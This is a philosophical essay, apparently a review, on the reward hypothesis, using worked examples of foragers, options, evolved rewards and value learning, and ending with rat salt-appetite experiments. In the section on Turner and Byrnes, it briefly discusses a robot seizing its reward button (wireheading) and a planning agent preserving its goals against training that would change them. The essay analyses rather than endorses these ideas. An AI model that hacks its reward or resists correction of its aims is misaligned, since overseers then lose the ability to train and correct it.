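| Depleted (it is short of salt) | 1 | 3 |

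If the reward depended only on the food, salt would have to be worth less than 1 to explain one choice and more than 1 to explain the other. An augmented state also includes the forager's own condition, so the same reward function explains both choices. The forager prefers sugar when replete and salt when depleted.

This treatment of the body is consistent with *Reward is enough*, which defines the agent as only the part of a system that makes decisions. The agent observes a shortage of salt just as it observes food, so the bodily signal does not need a special role in determining the reward.

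A forager that has never been depleted will still need some way to know that salt is now worth more.

An augmented state can also explain stranger reversals. In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to take another 0 or 1. If it always takes 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always takes the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1, with no variance. Suppose the agent dislikes risk and scores each strategy by its average total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 scores 0.75 and taking the opposite scores 1, so the agent should turn down the second payment whenever it received the first. An observer who saw only the second choice might think that the agent sometimes preferred less money. A reward can express this aim if it depends on the first payment as well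 as the second choice, but not if it depends on the second choice alone.

### What a signal is worth

So far the forager has known its own condition. Suppose instead that it is depleted on a quarter of days, and can tell which days these are only by stopping to attend to a signal from its body. If it ignores the signal and eats salt, it can expect

0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0

It does better to eat sugar every day and earn 1. If it attends to the signal, it can eat sugar when replete and salt when depleted, which earns it

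0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5

The signal is therefore worth 0.5 to the forager, which should attend to it if doing so reduces its reward by less than that, for instance by using energy or time. Silver and colleagues give the example of an animal having to turn its head to check for a predator.

The worth of the signal depends on how often the forager is depleted.

| Chance of being depleted | Reward without the signal | Reward with the signal | Worth of the signal |
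|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

If attending reduces the forager's reward by 0.3, it should attend only in the middle three cases. When shortages are rare it can eat sugar without checking, and when they are nearly constant it can eat salt without checking. The same forager would therefore start or stop responding to its body when moved from one place to another, without any change in its reward function.

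The signal's reliability also matters. Suppose the forager is depleted on a quarter of days and the signal is right three times out of four. In sixteen typical days, the forager is depleted on four, and the signal indicates depletion on three of them. It also wrongly indicates depletion on three of the other twelve days. The forager is therefore depleted on only half the days when the signal indicates depletion, so salt earns it an average of 1 on those days, the same as sugar. The signal is then worth nothing, even though it is usually right. If it were right 90% of the time, it would be worth 0.3.

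The forager can learn the value of checking from experience instead of calculating it, by treating checking as another action. If checking is worthwhile, days with a check will earn more on average. The forager is then selecting which signals to respond to, and it needs nothing beyond the reward to do so. Filters and interrupts of the kinds that Simon and others described could be how it does this quickly.

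### Abandoning a plan

A signal may also arrive while an agent is carrying out a plan. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) study agents that choose whole courses of action, which they call options, such as opening a door or travelling to a city. Each option has a rule for acting, a set of situations in which the agent can begin it, and a condition for stopping.

Suppose an agent normally finishes each option before it chooses another, and knows how much reward to expect from behaving in this way. Partway through option o, in situation s, it can compare two quantities:

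Q(s, o) = expected reward from finishing o and then continuing as usual

V(s) = expected reward from dropping o now and choosing afresh as usual

Sutton and colleagues prove that the agent never lowers its expected total reward by dropping o whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s), whatever situation it starts from. Doing so raises its expected reward if it has any chance of reaching a point where it would switch.

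To see why, suppose the agent uses the new rule for one option and then goes back to finishing whatever it starts. This can't lower its expected reward, because it switches only when switching has the larger expected reward. The same reasoning applies to each later option, so using the rule every time can't lower its expected reward either.

Suppose each step reduces the forager's reward by 0.1 and the trip ends with a single meal. The forager sets out for sugar while replete and becomes depleted with 5 steps to go. Continuing is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If there is salt 10 steps away, going there is worth 3 − 1 = 2, so the forager should change course. If the salt is 30 steps away, it is worth only 3 − 3 = 0, so the forager should carry on to the sugar. Comparing expected rewards therefore explains why the same bodily signal interrupts the forager in one case but not in the other.

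Sutton and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that travels across a space by heading for one landmark after another. The route took 600 steps when the agent had to reach each landmark before heading for the next. It took 474 when the agent could switch early and cut the corners, still more than the 425 steps of the shortest possible route. Switching early therefore removed most of the unnecessary steps with little extra computation.

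The result assumes that the agent's estimates of Q and V are correct wherever it switches, and that the description of its situation includes everything that affects what happens next. An agent that overrates whatever it isn't doing will keep abandoning good plans. The theorem leaves out the time and computation needed to make the comparison, which can be a good reason to check a plan only occasionally. It also concerns expected reward, so an agent may switch for good reasons and still get less reward than if it had kept its plan.

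Finally, the environment must respond only to what the agent does, not to its willingness to give up. Suppose investors will back a founder only if they expect her to stay with her company. With their backing, she has an even chance of earning 10. Otherwise the company starts to fail, and she loses 4 if she stays but nothing if she leaves. A founder who always stays can expect 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3. One who leaves when the company starts to fail could expect 5 with backing, but she gets nothing if investors can tell that she would leave. The theorem implies that leaving is better, because 5 is more than 3, but it assumes that investors would back her either way.

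### Glukhov's objections

Commitments like the founder's are central to Glukhov's case against Silver and colleagues. He describes commitment to a policy as deliberately suboptimal and concludes that nobody can reduce it to incentives or reward. The founder's case suggests otherwise, because she can expect 3 instead of 0 if she commits. She does better by comparing whole policies in advance than by deciding at every moment whether to continue. If investors instead judge her by her past conduct, she will lose future backing if she leaves, and a correct estimate of the value of leaving will include that loss. But reward maximisation explains her commitment only if she has some way to bind herself or a reputation to protect.

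Glukhov also argues that typical criminals earn less over a lifetime than they could have earned by lawful work, yet crime persists. A defender of reward maximisation could appeal to discounting. Suppose a robbery brings 10 now and nothing later, while a job brings 2 now and 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of γ, the job is worth 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 if γ is 0.9 but only about 6.7 if γ is 0.7. Someone with the lower discount factor maximises his discounted reward by committing the robbery. This explanation would be more convincing if the same discount factor also predicted how much he saves or how long he stayed at school.

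Another difficulty is that people make some decisions too rarely to learn their value by trial and error. Few people start enough companies to learn what starting one is worth, or to separate their skill from their luck. Glukhov thinks that people rely on norms, habits and rules of thumb instead. Silver and colleagues expect agents to generalise from earlier experience, and an agent with limited time may collect more reward by using a rule of thumb than by attempting a full calculation. This reply is reasonable, but it means an agent's behaviour may fit reward maximisation only loosely, because even a good rule of thumb sometimes gives bad answers.

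Glukhov's objection about perception concerns trade-offs. Sending a signal to the brain along several channels reduces errors but uses more resources. In his formula, the result of using N channels is proportional to

−αfᴺ − βN

where f is roughly the chance of an error in one channel, α is how much an error matters and β is the cost of each channel. If f = 0.1, α = 100 and β = 1, the total loss is 11 with one channel, 3 with two and 3.1 with three, so two is best. If an error matters ten times as much, three is best. Glukhov objects that there is no objective way to measure errors and channels in the same units. But a reward function is itself a way of putting them in the same units. The objection therefore doesn't show that a maximiser would be unable to make the trade-off, although it does raise the question of what sets the exchange rate in an animal, which depends on where its reward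 function comes from.

Glukhov also distinguishes optimisation from invention. An evolving animal might gradually add channels, but he can't imagine any such process leading to a block code, which adds a short summary to data so that a receiver can repair errors. He doesn't prove that this is impossible. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to plan with a learned model of its environment, so it can evaluate actions it has never tried.

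The objection about habituation is more serious. Habituation is learning not to respond to an irrelevant stimulus, and Glukhov thinks it needs special mechanisms, because the stimulus may become relevant again. The forager's payoffs explain why it would learn to ignore the signal. When the forager is depleted on only 5% of days, the signal adds 0.1 to its reward, so it should stop attending if attending takes away 0.3. But suppose it stops, eats only sugar, and then shortages become common. Sugar still gives it a reward of 1 per day, so its rewards don't show that it could now get more. A simple learner could go on eating sugar indefinitely. A forager that knew its world might change would check occasionally, even when checking lowered its expected reward for that day. So maximising reward over the long run favours the right behaviour, but a learner needs some way of exploring to find it.

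### Rewards fitted after the fact

Several of these replies add something to the reward, the state or the discount factor. Critics could therefore object that reward maximisation can explain any behaviour, much as economists can keep tastes fixed by redescribing the options. One can define a reward of 1 for doing what the agent did and 0 for everything else. If the state includes the agent's whole history, even completely erratic behaviour maximises that reward.

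Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that intelligent abilities arise from pursuing simple rewards that aren't defined in terms of those abilities. A reward for correctly identifying objects would explain very little about perception, whereas a reward for food would explain more if the agent had to learn to identify objects to eat.

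Adding to the state therefore makes the explanation harder to test. A reward that depends only on a few features of the current situation gives definite predictions, which may be wrong. Each addition to the state allows the reward to fit more behaviour, until it could fit any behaviour. The forager's bodily condition is a reasonable addition because experimenters can measure the salt in its blood without watching what it eats.

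Experimenters could answer the charge by estimating payoffs from one set of choices and using them to predict choices in other situations. Suppose no meal is worth 0 and sugar is worth 1. If a depleted forager is indifferent between certain sugar and a one-in-three chance of salt, salt is worth 3 to it. If a replete forager is indifferent between no meal and an even chance of sugar or salt, salt is worth −1. Experimenters could measure effort in the same units. If a forager is indifferent between doing nothing and making an effort for a 40% chance of sugar, the effort has a payoff of −0.4.

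| New situation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Depleted on 25% of days, and checking costs 0.4 | The forager checks its condition |
| Depleted on 5% of days, and checking costs 0.4 | It doesn't check |
| Depleted on 25% of days, and the signal is right 75% of the time | It doesn't check if checking costs anything |
| Depleted, with sugar nearby and salt a trip away that costs 1.5 | It goes to the salt |
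| The same, but the trip costs 2.5 | It eats the sugar |

These predictions assume that the forager has had time to learn how often it is depleted and how reliable the signal is. If an experienced forager still went to the salt however much it lost by making the trip, the assumed payoffs would be wrong, and one explanation would be a priority signal that overrides them. A theorist could add a reward for seeking salt, but would then have to say what other behaviour to expect from that reward.

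Testing the same reward in different environments is also important. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments although no single reward suits them all. An experimenter who fitted a new reward function in each environment might therefore succeed every time, even if no fixed reward explained the animal's behaviour across all of them. Abel and colleagues also describe an efficient procedure that finds one reward for a given task across a finite set of environments whenever such a reward exists, so experimenters can check whether a common explanation is possible before looking for it in an animal.

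Success in these tests would support the view that a particular animal maximises a fixed reward. To test whether maximising reward is enough to produce the selection of signals, researchers could train programs on a reward for food alone, in worlds where shortages are rare, common or nearly constant. If the programs learned to check their condition only in the worlds where checking increased their reward, the reward for food would have been enough to produce selection. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that performs well at maximising reward, perhaps by methods not yet discovered, so they could blame the program's learning method. A better counterexample would be an agent that collected as much reward as its world allowed and still couldn't tell which signals to respond to.

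## Whether the reward itself can change without a further level

A program that learns from a reward for food keeps that reward until its programmer changes it. People's rewards seem less fixed. A man who found running a chore at twenty may find it rewarding at forty, and anyone who explains his behaviour by reward then has to explain what changed the reward. If a higher reward changed it, the sufficiency claim still holds in a slightly different form. Otherwise, the cause may have been a priority signal.

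### What an extra level could be

Writers who think that reward needs an extra level have had several different things in mind.

| What is added | Example | Can a defender of reward maximisation accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another input to the reward function | The forager's shortage of salt | Yes, because the function stays fixed |
| A separate training signal for each part of the agent | Perception that learns from prediction errors | Yes, if the agent as a whole still pursues one reward |
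| A higher-order reward | A reward for health that selects other rewards | Yes, but the higher-order reward is then the fixed one |
| A process outside the agent | Evolution | Yes, if the reward stays fixed during one lifetime |

Suppose an agent can adopt either a reward for grapes or a reward for cheese, and has a higher-order reward for health. A month of pursuing grapes brings it 5 units of health and a month of pursuing cheese brings 8, so it adopts the reward for cheese. If it moves somewhere with better grapes, it switches. A defender of reward maximisation can treat adopting a reward as one more action that the agent takes to maximise its reward for health, even though an observer would think its basic preference had changed.

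A defender of reward maximisation can't accept a process that revises the reward during an agent's life and improves it by a standard that no reward expresses.

### A standard that learning can't improve

Sripada argues that no reinforcement learner can improve its own reward function in this way. He presented the argument in May 2026 at UMass Amherst's *The First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, the day after de Font-Reaulx had presented evidentialism there. It runs roughly as follows:

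1. Learning improves something according to a standard.
2. In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the standard, and learning improves the value estimates and the policy.
3. To improve the reward function by learning, the agent would need another standard to judge it by.
4. That other standard would then be a higher-order reward function, which the agent could not improve in turn.
5. So every reinforcement learner has some reward function that it cannot learn to revise.

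Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and none for grapes. It may end up with grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which path leads to the cheese. But if its value estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it will choose the cheese. Sripada infers that an agent with a bad reward function can't knowingly and competently do good instead, and so isn't truly responsible for what it does.

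He considers several ways the reward might change without a further level. Putting the agent in a larger world gives it more ways to get cheese but no reason to prefer grapes. Making it sometimes choose at random only makes it less predictable. Moral reasoning looks more promising. An agent rewarded for doing whatever morality requires might begin by deceiving people whenever it benefits. It might then ask whether it could rationally want everyone to act that way, and stop. However, an agent rewarded for serving its own interests could follow the same reasoning and have no motive to act on the conclusion.

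Experience can correct a bad starting belief. If one person thinks a coin is probably biased towards heads and another thinks it probably isn't, they will come to agree after enough tosses, provided neither began with complete certainty. Experience might correct a bad starting reward function in the same way, so that agents with different reward functions come to agree about what to pursue.

Sripada replies that this comparison matches the wrong parts. Degrees of belief correspond to value estimates, because learning changes both. The reward function corresponds to the standard by which beliefs count as accurate, such as the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it doesn't. A dry week may lead her to change her forecast, but it gives her no reason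 to stop wanting a low penalty. The two people agree about the coin because they both want accurate beliefs. Agents with different reward functions have no such common standard, and experience may only make one of them better at finding cheese and the other better at finding grapes.

This reply seems right, but the argument establishes only that an agent can't improve its highest standard by that standard. It leaves open whether the reward can change in some other way. Suppose running gives a man a reward of 0.5 per hour and staying in gives him 1, and his nervous system raises the reward for running by 1% with every hour he runs. If his friends drag him out for a total of 70 hours of running, it will become more rewarding than staying in. No higher-order reward selected running. His nervous system follows a fixed rule, but the rule doesn't serve to increase any quantity, so it is not an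 optimisation target.

A reward can therefore change without a further level if the change needs only a cause. If the change must also be an improvement, something must make the new reward better than the old one, and premise 3 applies. This is the same distinction as the one between causes and reasons in Hume's challenge.

Sripada also allows that much of what people find rewarding is acquired. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. The fan's innate rewards include the sight of athletic skill and companionship with his father and friends. The team itself becomes a source of reward through a process Sripada calls attachment. Only the innate basis that guides such attachments is then "prespecified".

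This makes the argument more plausible for people, but also makes the fixed part harder to find. Suppose the fan loses touch with his friends, the team plays badly for years, and he still cares whether it wins. His attachment has then outlasted everything that produced it, and we can no longer infer much about what he wants from the innate basis.

### Goals that produce rewards

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield give acquired goals a larger role. They point out that a video game can send a program a score, but nothing in nature sends one to an animal. They also find it harder to treat moods and moral attitudes as part of the agent's environment than hunger. One example is the attitudes that make a hamburger less valuable to a committed vegetarian.

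They propose that people form "setpoints", desired levels of things like financial stability, moral worth or health. A person's reward is then the amount by which an event brings her closer to her setpoints. Suppose a woman is 4 units short of her goal for savings and 3 short of her goal for fitness. If we measure distance as on a map, she is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units away. Her rewards for one unit of progress are

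savings: 5 − √(3² + 3²) = 0.76

fitness: 5 − √(4² + 2²) = 0.53

so she works overtime. Once she is only 1 unit short of her savings goal, a unit of savings brings her a reward of 0.16 and a unit of fitness 0.93, so she goes running. If she then decides to learn the violin, practising will bring her closer to a goal she didn't have before, and so will bring a reward it didn't bring last week.

This explains how a new goal could produce new rewards, but not why she adopted that goal. If she learned to want it, de Font-Reaulx's regress objection applies, because the learning would need an earlier target.

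Juechems and Summerfield describe a person's ultimate goal as an equilibrium among all her goals, something like wellbeing, but that equilibrium can't be what selects the goals. In the example, the woman could reduce her distance from 5 to 3 just by lowering her savings goal to what she already has. Her reward would be 2, more than twice what she gets from the overtime. If she chose goals to minimise her distance from them, she would always choose goals she had already met, like someone who enters the desire machine. People sometimes lower their goals, but they also take up difficult projects when they could have left things as they were.

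Another way to stop the regress is to deny that a reward or an earlier goal has to select a new motive. Aaron Sloman argued in 2009 that an agent's architecture, the way its mechanisms fit together, can trigger a motive even though the agent expects no reward from acting on it. For example, a baby might have a mechanism that makes it want to grasp any small object it sees nearby, even if it doesn't expect to enjoy this. Evolution may have preserved the mechanism because babies who had it learned more about objects.

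A defender of sufficiency could reply that grasping must be rewarding for the baby. The defender would then have to say what else this reward should lead the baby to do, such as learning to pull a string that brings objects closer. Otherwise, the reward would only be fitted to the behaviour afterwards. If the urge to grasp kept returning however disappointing the results, and the baby learned nothing else for the sake of grasping, Sloman's description would fit better. The mechanism would then resemble a priority signal, but it would determine only which motives arise, and reward could still determine which of them the baby acts on.

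### Rewards that evolution selects

In Sloman's account, evolution can select a motive without giving the agent any reward for acting on it. It could also select the reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, approach this by distinguishing reward from fitness, a measure of how well an agent does over its life, which in nature corresponds to reproductive success. The best reward function is the one that leads a learning agent to the highest expected fitness:

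r* = the r that maximises E[fitness of an agent that learns from r]

The expectation covers the environments the agent might be born into. The best reward need not be fitness itself. In computer experiments, Singh and colleagues found many reward functions that did better than the obvious reward for the task, even in simple problems.

Suppose an animal that is rewarded only for producing offspring learns very slowly, because the reward is so rare, and leaves 3 offspring on average. Another animal is rewarded for sweet tastes and quickly learns what to eat. In nine out of ten places, sweet food is nourishing and this animal leaves 10 offspring, while in the tenth, sweet food is harmful and the animal leaves 2. Its average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, so natural selection favours the reward for sweetness. Animals in the tenth place will then learn to seek food that harms them, even though their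 learning works normally.

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, counts only part of an animal as the agent, as Silver and colleagues do. The part that issues the reward, which he calls the critic, is in the animal's nervous system but counts as part of the agent's environment. The theory takes the critic's signal as given and doesn't explain how the critic produces it. With the boundary drawn this way, even the vegetarian's moral attitude could be in the learner's environment. But she probably learned that attitude, and if so, part of what determines her rewards is learned.

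*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) reports a simulation in which agents were born, learned and died, and their rewards for eating and moving evolved. The agents evolved smaller rewards for movement when food was scarcer or when the experimenters periodically moved the food. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal food. The last two results would be expected if selection acts on a reward only to the extent that it affects survival.

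Evolution is an extra level in that it changes rewards from outside, but it needn't be a higher-order reward. The reward functions of animals that leave more descendants become more common, even though nobody writes down a fitness function and no animal has to pursue one. So the series of rewards that select other rewards can end with a process that has no aim. Sripada can accept this, since he says a designer or biology has to supply the reward function in advance. Evolution is also too slow to explain why one man comes to enjoy running.

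### A bird that has to practise

Evolution also doesn't have to give each animal a single reward. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, the post about the man and the spider, Steven Byrnes also asks what reward would get a young bird to learn its song. The bird's brain can already judge how good a song sounds. A reward for good singing would teach the bird which notes to produce. But the bird also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and it most needs to practise when it sings badly.

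Suppose a song's quality q ranges from 0 to 1, and an hour of foraging brings a reward of 0.5.

| Reward for an hour of singing | Beginner (q = 0.2) | Expert (q = 0.9) | Effect on the song itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.2, so it forages | 0.9, so it sings | Improves |
| 1 − q | 0.8, so it practises | 0.1, so it forages | Gets worse |

Neither reward works for both purposes. A reward for improvement would also fail, because a bird that improved by only 0.01 an hour would give up, even though it may most need to continue. Byrnes proposes that the part of the brain that controls the notes should receive q, and the part that allocates time should receive a signal that rises as q falls. He cites neuroscientific work by Fee and Goldberg as evidence that songbirds' brains do this.

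Combining the two signals into one reward can discourage the bird from singing well. Suppose the bird receives q for its present song plus a bonus for practising of 2 × (1 − average), where the average covers its last 100 songs. A better song raises the reward immediately, and a poor average makes practice attractive. But a song that is 0.1 better also reduces the bonus by 0.002 for each of the next 100 songs, or 0.2 in all, so a far-sighted bird would lose more than it gained by singing well. This shows why separate signals may be much easier to build, though it doesn't prove that no single reward could work.

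A defender could rightly say that a reward for mating would in principle make the bird practise, because a bird that knew good singers attract mates would practise in order to mate later. But a young bird can't learn this by trial and error, because the reward would arrive long after it needed to practise. Byrnes compares this with the aim of not dying, which is also hard to learn by failing at it.

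Byrnes objects that Silver and his colleagues did not clearly separate learning within a lifetime from evolution. If evolution is the maximiser, the claim that maximisation produces intelligence is trivial, since evolution produced us. If the claim is that one reward trains the whole brain during a lifetime, he thinks it is mostly false. He anticipates the reply that a system with several training signals is just a more sophisticated reinforcement learner. A defender can give this reply if they claim only that the bird's behaviour serves one long-run quantity, but not if they also claim that this quantity trains every part of the bird.

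### Rewards that an agent doesn't pursue

So far the agent has pursued whatever reward it receives. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that training with reward does not generally produce reward optimisers, meaning agents that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendencies to act and don't require it to have a model of the world.

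Suppose a robot that sees rubbish picks it up with probability p. After it has done so, a simple policy-gradient rule raises the log-odds of picking up rubbish by

α × reward × (1 − p)

where α is the learning rate. With p = 0.5, α = 1 and a reward of 1, the log-odds go from 0 to 0.5 and p rises to about 0.62. The reward strengthens what the robot has just done, and nothing in the rule requires the robot to represent the reward or care about it.

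Suppose a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, and the robot finds this out. Turner thinks it would have no reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its tendency to put rubbish away, not any tendency to seek the button. If it can plan, it may also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that it would then put away less rubbish. This is goal preservation again, with a goal that differs from the training reward.

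Against the usual reply that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching a goal. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants but did not produce animals that care mainly about that. Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods eventually maximise reward, but they assume that the agent tries every action often enough. An agent in the real world that tried every action would soon kill itself.

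Turner allows that reward can become the target. If the robot pressed the button early in training, the rule would strengthen button-pressing, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand what the button does. He also grants that some people care about reward for its own sake. An agent's eventual goals therefore depend on what it did, and perhaps thought about, when it was rewarded.

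The result may be different for an agent that plans with a model of the world. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes such an agent as a planner with desires, plus a simple process that edits the desires to match the rewards. If the planner gives something 10 points but it brings a reward of −5, the process makes whatever the planner was thinking about less desirable. The planner acts on its present desires and has no direct access to the reward function. Byrnes writes in *Reward Function Design* that complex plans generally involve consulting the learned value function.

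This also helps explain why the planner may never come to want the reward signal itself. Suppose a child has learned that sweets bring a reward of 1. Later she learns that certain signals in her brain accompany the same reward. She already predicts that reward correctly, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the editing process has nothing to correct. She goes on wanting sweets, and learning about the signals doesn't make her want them. Byrnes expects most people to have some desire for the reward itself, but only as one desire among others.

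On this picture, the planner and the editing process together are a reward maximiser, while the planner alone has aims that the editing process keeps changing. The planner may not want those changes. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his brain made him prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if it gradually made him stop loving his children.

Sripada's argument is about agents that judge their actions accurately by the reward function. Turner's robot may never become such an agent, so its aims can change while its reward function stays the same. But this doesn't show that agents can rationally revise their aims, because the training improves the robot's aims only by a standard that the robot doesn't share, and may do damage from the robot's own point of view.

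### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx also separates the reward from what the agent pursues, but he thinks the agent can learn from rewards what it should pursue. In his formal model of evidentialism, the mind tries to increase a hidden quantity called basic value, and an unobserved parameter θ determines how much of it each step has. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about θ, updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule when a signal arrives, and values an option by averaging over the hypotheses.

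Suppose a lawyer is deciding whether to spend her evenings working or seeing friends, and considers two hypotheses about what matters. If achievement matters, an evening of work has a basic value of 1 and an evening with friends has 0. If company matters, the values are reversed. She starts with probabilities of 0.8 for achievement and 0.2 for company, so an evening of work is worth 0.8 to her and an evening with friends is worth 0.2.

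Then she wins a promotion and feels flat. The chance of her feeling flat was 0.1 if achievement mattered and 0.6 if company did.

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of feeling flat | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement matters | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| Company matters | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.6 |

The products add up to 0.2, and dividing each by 0.2 gives the new probabilities. Friends are now worth 0.6 and work 0.4, so her preference has reversed. She may have thought she wanted these things for their own sake, yet she changed her preference between them in response to evidence. On this account, θ was the same throughout.

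The model also gives her a reason to look for such evidence. If she had to choose for good without knowing how the promotion would feel, she would choose work and expect 0.8. If she can wait, there is a 0.2 chance that she will feel flat, choose friends and expect 0.6, and a 0.8 chance that she won't, in which case her probability for achievement rises to 0.9 and she chooses work. Waiting is therefore worth

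0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.84

or 0.04 more than choosing at once. An agent that is uncertain about what matters should attend to signals about it and be wary of decisions it can't undo. This supports part of the selection claim without a priority signal.

The weakness of the account is that signals can mislead. Suppose achievement really is what matters, but the lawyer has an undiagnosed illness that makes everything feel flat. If her next success feels just as flat and she interprets the feeling in the same way, her probability for achievement falls from 0.4 to 0.1. After a third success it is below 0.02, so further experience makes her more confident in the wrong hypothesis. If she knew about the illness, and knew that it would make her feel equally flat whichever hypothesis was true, the feeling would not be evidence for either, and her probability would stay at 0.8.

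De Font-Reaulx excludes such cases by assuming that the signals are not systematically misleading. He also assumes that the agent's model is adequate. If the model were inadequate, Dietrich and List's difficulty would return, since no signal could lead the lawyer to value knowledge if she had never considered that it might matter.

### Ant larvae

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) have a similar view. They observe that people say things like "I thought I wanted X, but then I tried it", as though their beliefs about their own values could be wrong. If so, these beliefs need evidence, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest that reward provides it.

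Their example is eating escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Someone who doesn't know what they are enjoys the taste and concludes that they are good. When he learns what they are, he feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Then he hears that they are healthy and, because he already values health, thinks better of them without any new reward. Finally, he reflects that people feel disgust at putting insects in their mouths regardless of what they value. His disgust is therefore weak evidence about his values, and he partly restores his earlier opinion. He discounts the disgust as the lawyer would discount her flat feeling if she knew she was ill.

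A reader's comment, *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, raises the case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but doesn't endorse it and avoids doing it. Intuitively, his refusal expresses his values better than his pleasure does. Wentworth and Lorell's account lets him discount the pleasure if he can attribute it to something other than his values. But another sadist could attribute his guilt to his upbringing and discount that instead. Both would be explaining away an unwelcome signal, and the account needs a way to decide which of them is right.

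In a later post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell explain what such beliefs are about by comparing values to an object that exists only on a television screen. Viewers can still discover a scratch on it or predict that a shiny spot will reappear, because the pictures fit together as views of one object. Likewise, a person has values to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes the rewards she receives.

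Unlike de Font-Reaulx, they allow values to change. Their examples are ageing and pregnancy, when the body may send different rewards for years. Values have changed if two valuations, one for the earlier period and one for the later, describe the rewards more compactly than one does. Suppose it takes 10 symbols to describe a valuation, 5 to record when it changed and 2 to list each exception. A woman found parties rewarding on 20 occasions in her youth and unpleasant on 20 later ones. A single valuation takes 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 symbols, and two valuations take 10 + 10 + 5 = 25, so her values changed. With only 4 exceptions, scattered over the years, a single valuation would take 18 symbols, and the exceptions would look like odd signals.

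This test is useful because it specifies what evidence would count for and against a change. But one could also describe the woman as having a single valuation that depends on her age, and this might take 25 symbols too. Similarly, a commenter on the post suggests that an animal that seeks salt only when it is short of salt values a stable bodily condition throughout. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this is right if a single valuation best describes the rewards. The answer then depends on which descriptions are short, and so partly on the language we write them in.

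Another commenter questions how people tell reliable rewards from unreliable ones. Wentworth and Lorell say that someone who feels a drug rush will think that something is interfering with his rewards. The commenter replies that some users think the drug is wonderful and just want more. Both kinds of user can explain the same rush consistently. The user who discounts it seems to be relying on what he already wants to be like, and if so, he is using his values to interpret the evidence for them.

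### Whether the target is still fixed

Evidentialism answers the regress objection to acquired goals. The lawyer doesn't need an earlier goal to explain why she came to value company, because every change of this kind revises her estimate of basic value, for better or worse. Evidentialism also strengthens the comparison with Bayesian learning. Sripada objected that degrees of belief correspond to value estimates, not to the reward function. In de Font-Reaulx's model, the agent has degrees of belief about what matters, so two agents who share θ can start with different opinions and come to agree.

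But they agree only because they share θ. If θ makes achievement matter for one agent and cruelty for another, good evidence will make the second agent more reliably cruel. The lawyer also needs the probabilities that connect signals with hypotheses, such as the 0.1 and 0.6 in her case, and she could learn them only by relying on other assumptions about how her feelings relate to what matters. For Sripada's purposes, θ is therefore a prespecified reward function that the agent can't see.

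De Font-Reaulx could reply that he defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and not as a property that the agent happens to be wired to pursue. He leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. For example, he imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness, and we could explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy.

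But the reply makes learning hard to explain. If nothing makes one of Kurt's opinions about holiness more accurate than another, his opinions can change but can't improve. If his nervous system determines which opinion is accurate, his target is as fixed as Sripada says. Kurt could avoid both results if basic value consisted in things that were worth pursuing whatever his nervous system favoured. A man whose nervous system rewarded cruelty might then discover that cruelty was a mistake. But he would still need signals that didn't systematically mislead him about what is worth pursuing, and natural selection need not have provided them, since it favoured whatever signals led to more descendants.

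## What animal experiments show

Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so an experimenter can make them salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. They are then in nearly the same position as the forager that went straight to the salt, and their behaviour shows how much a new bodily need can change what an animal does before it has learned anything about that need.

### A lever that predicts salt

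In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) trained 12 rats in a chamber with three retractable levers. When one lever came out of the wall, with a sound, a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by a sugar solution, and the third was followed by nothing. The solutions came whatever the rat did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

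After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the injections had not simply made them more active or fonder of levers. They did not taste the salt solution again until later that day, when they mostly showed signs of pleasure.

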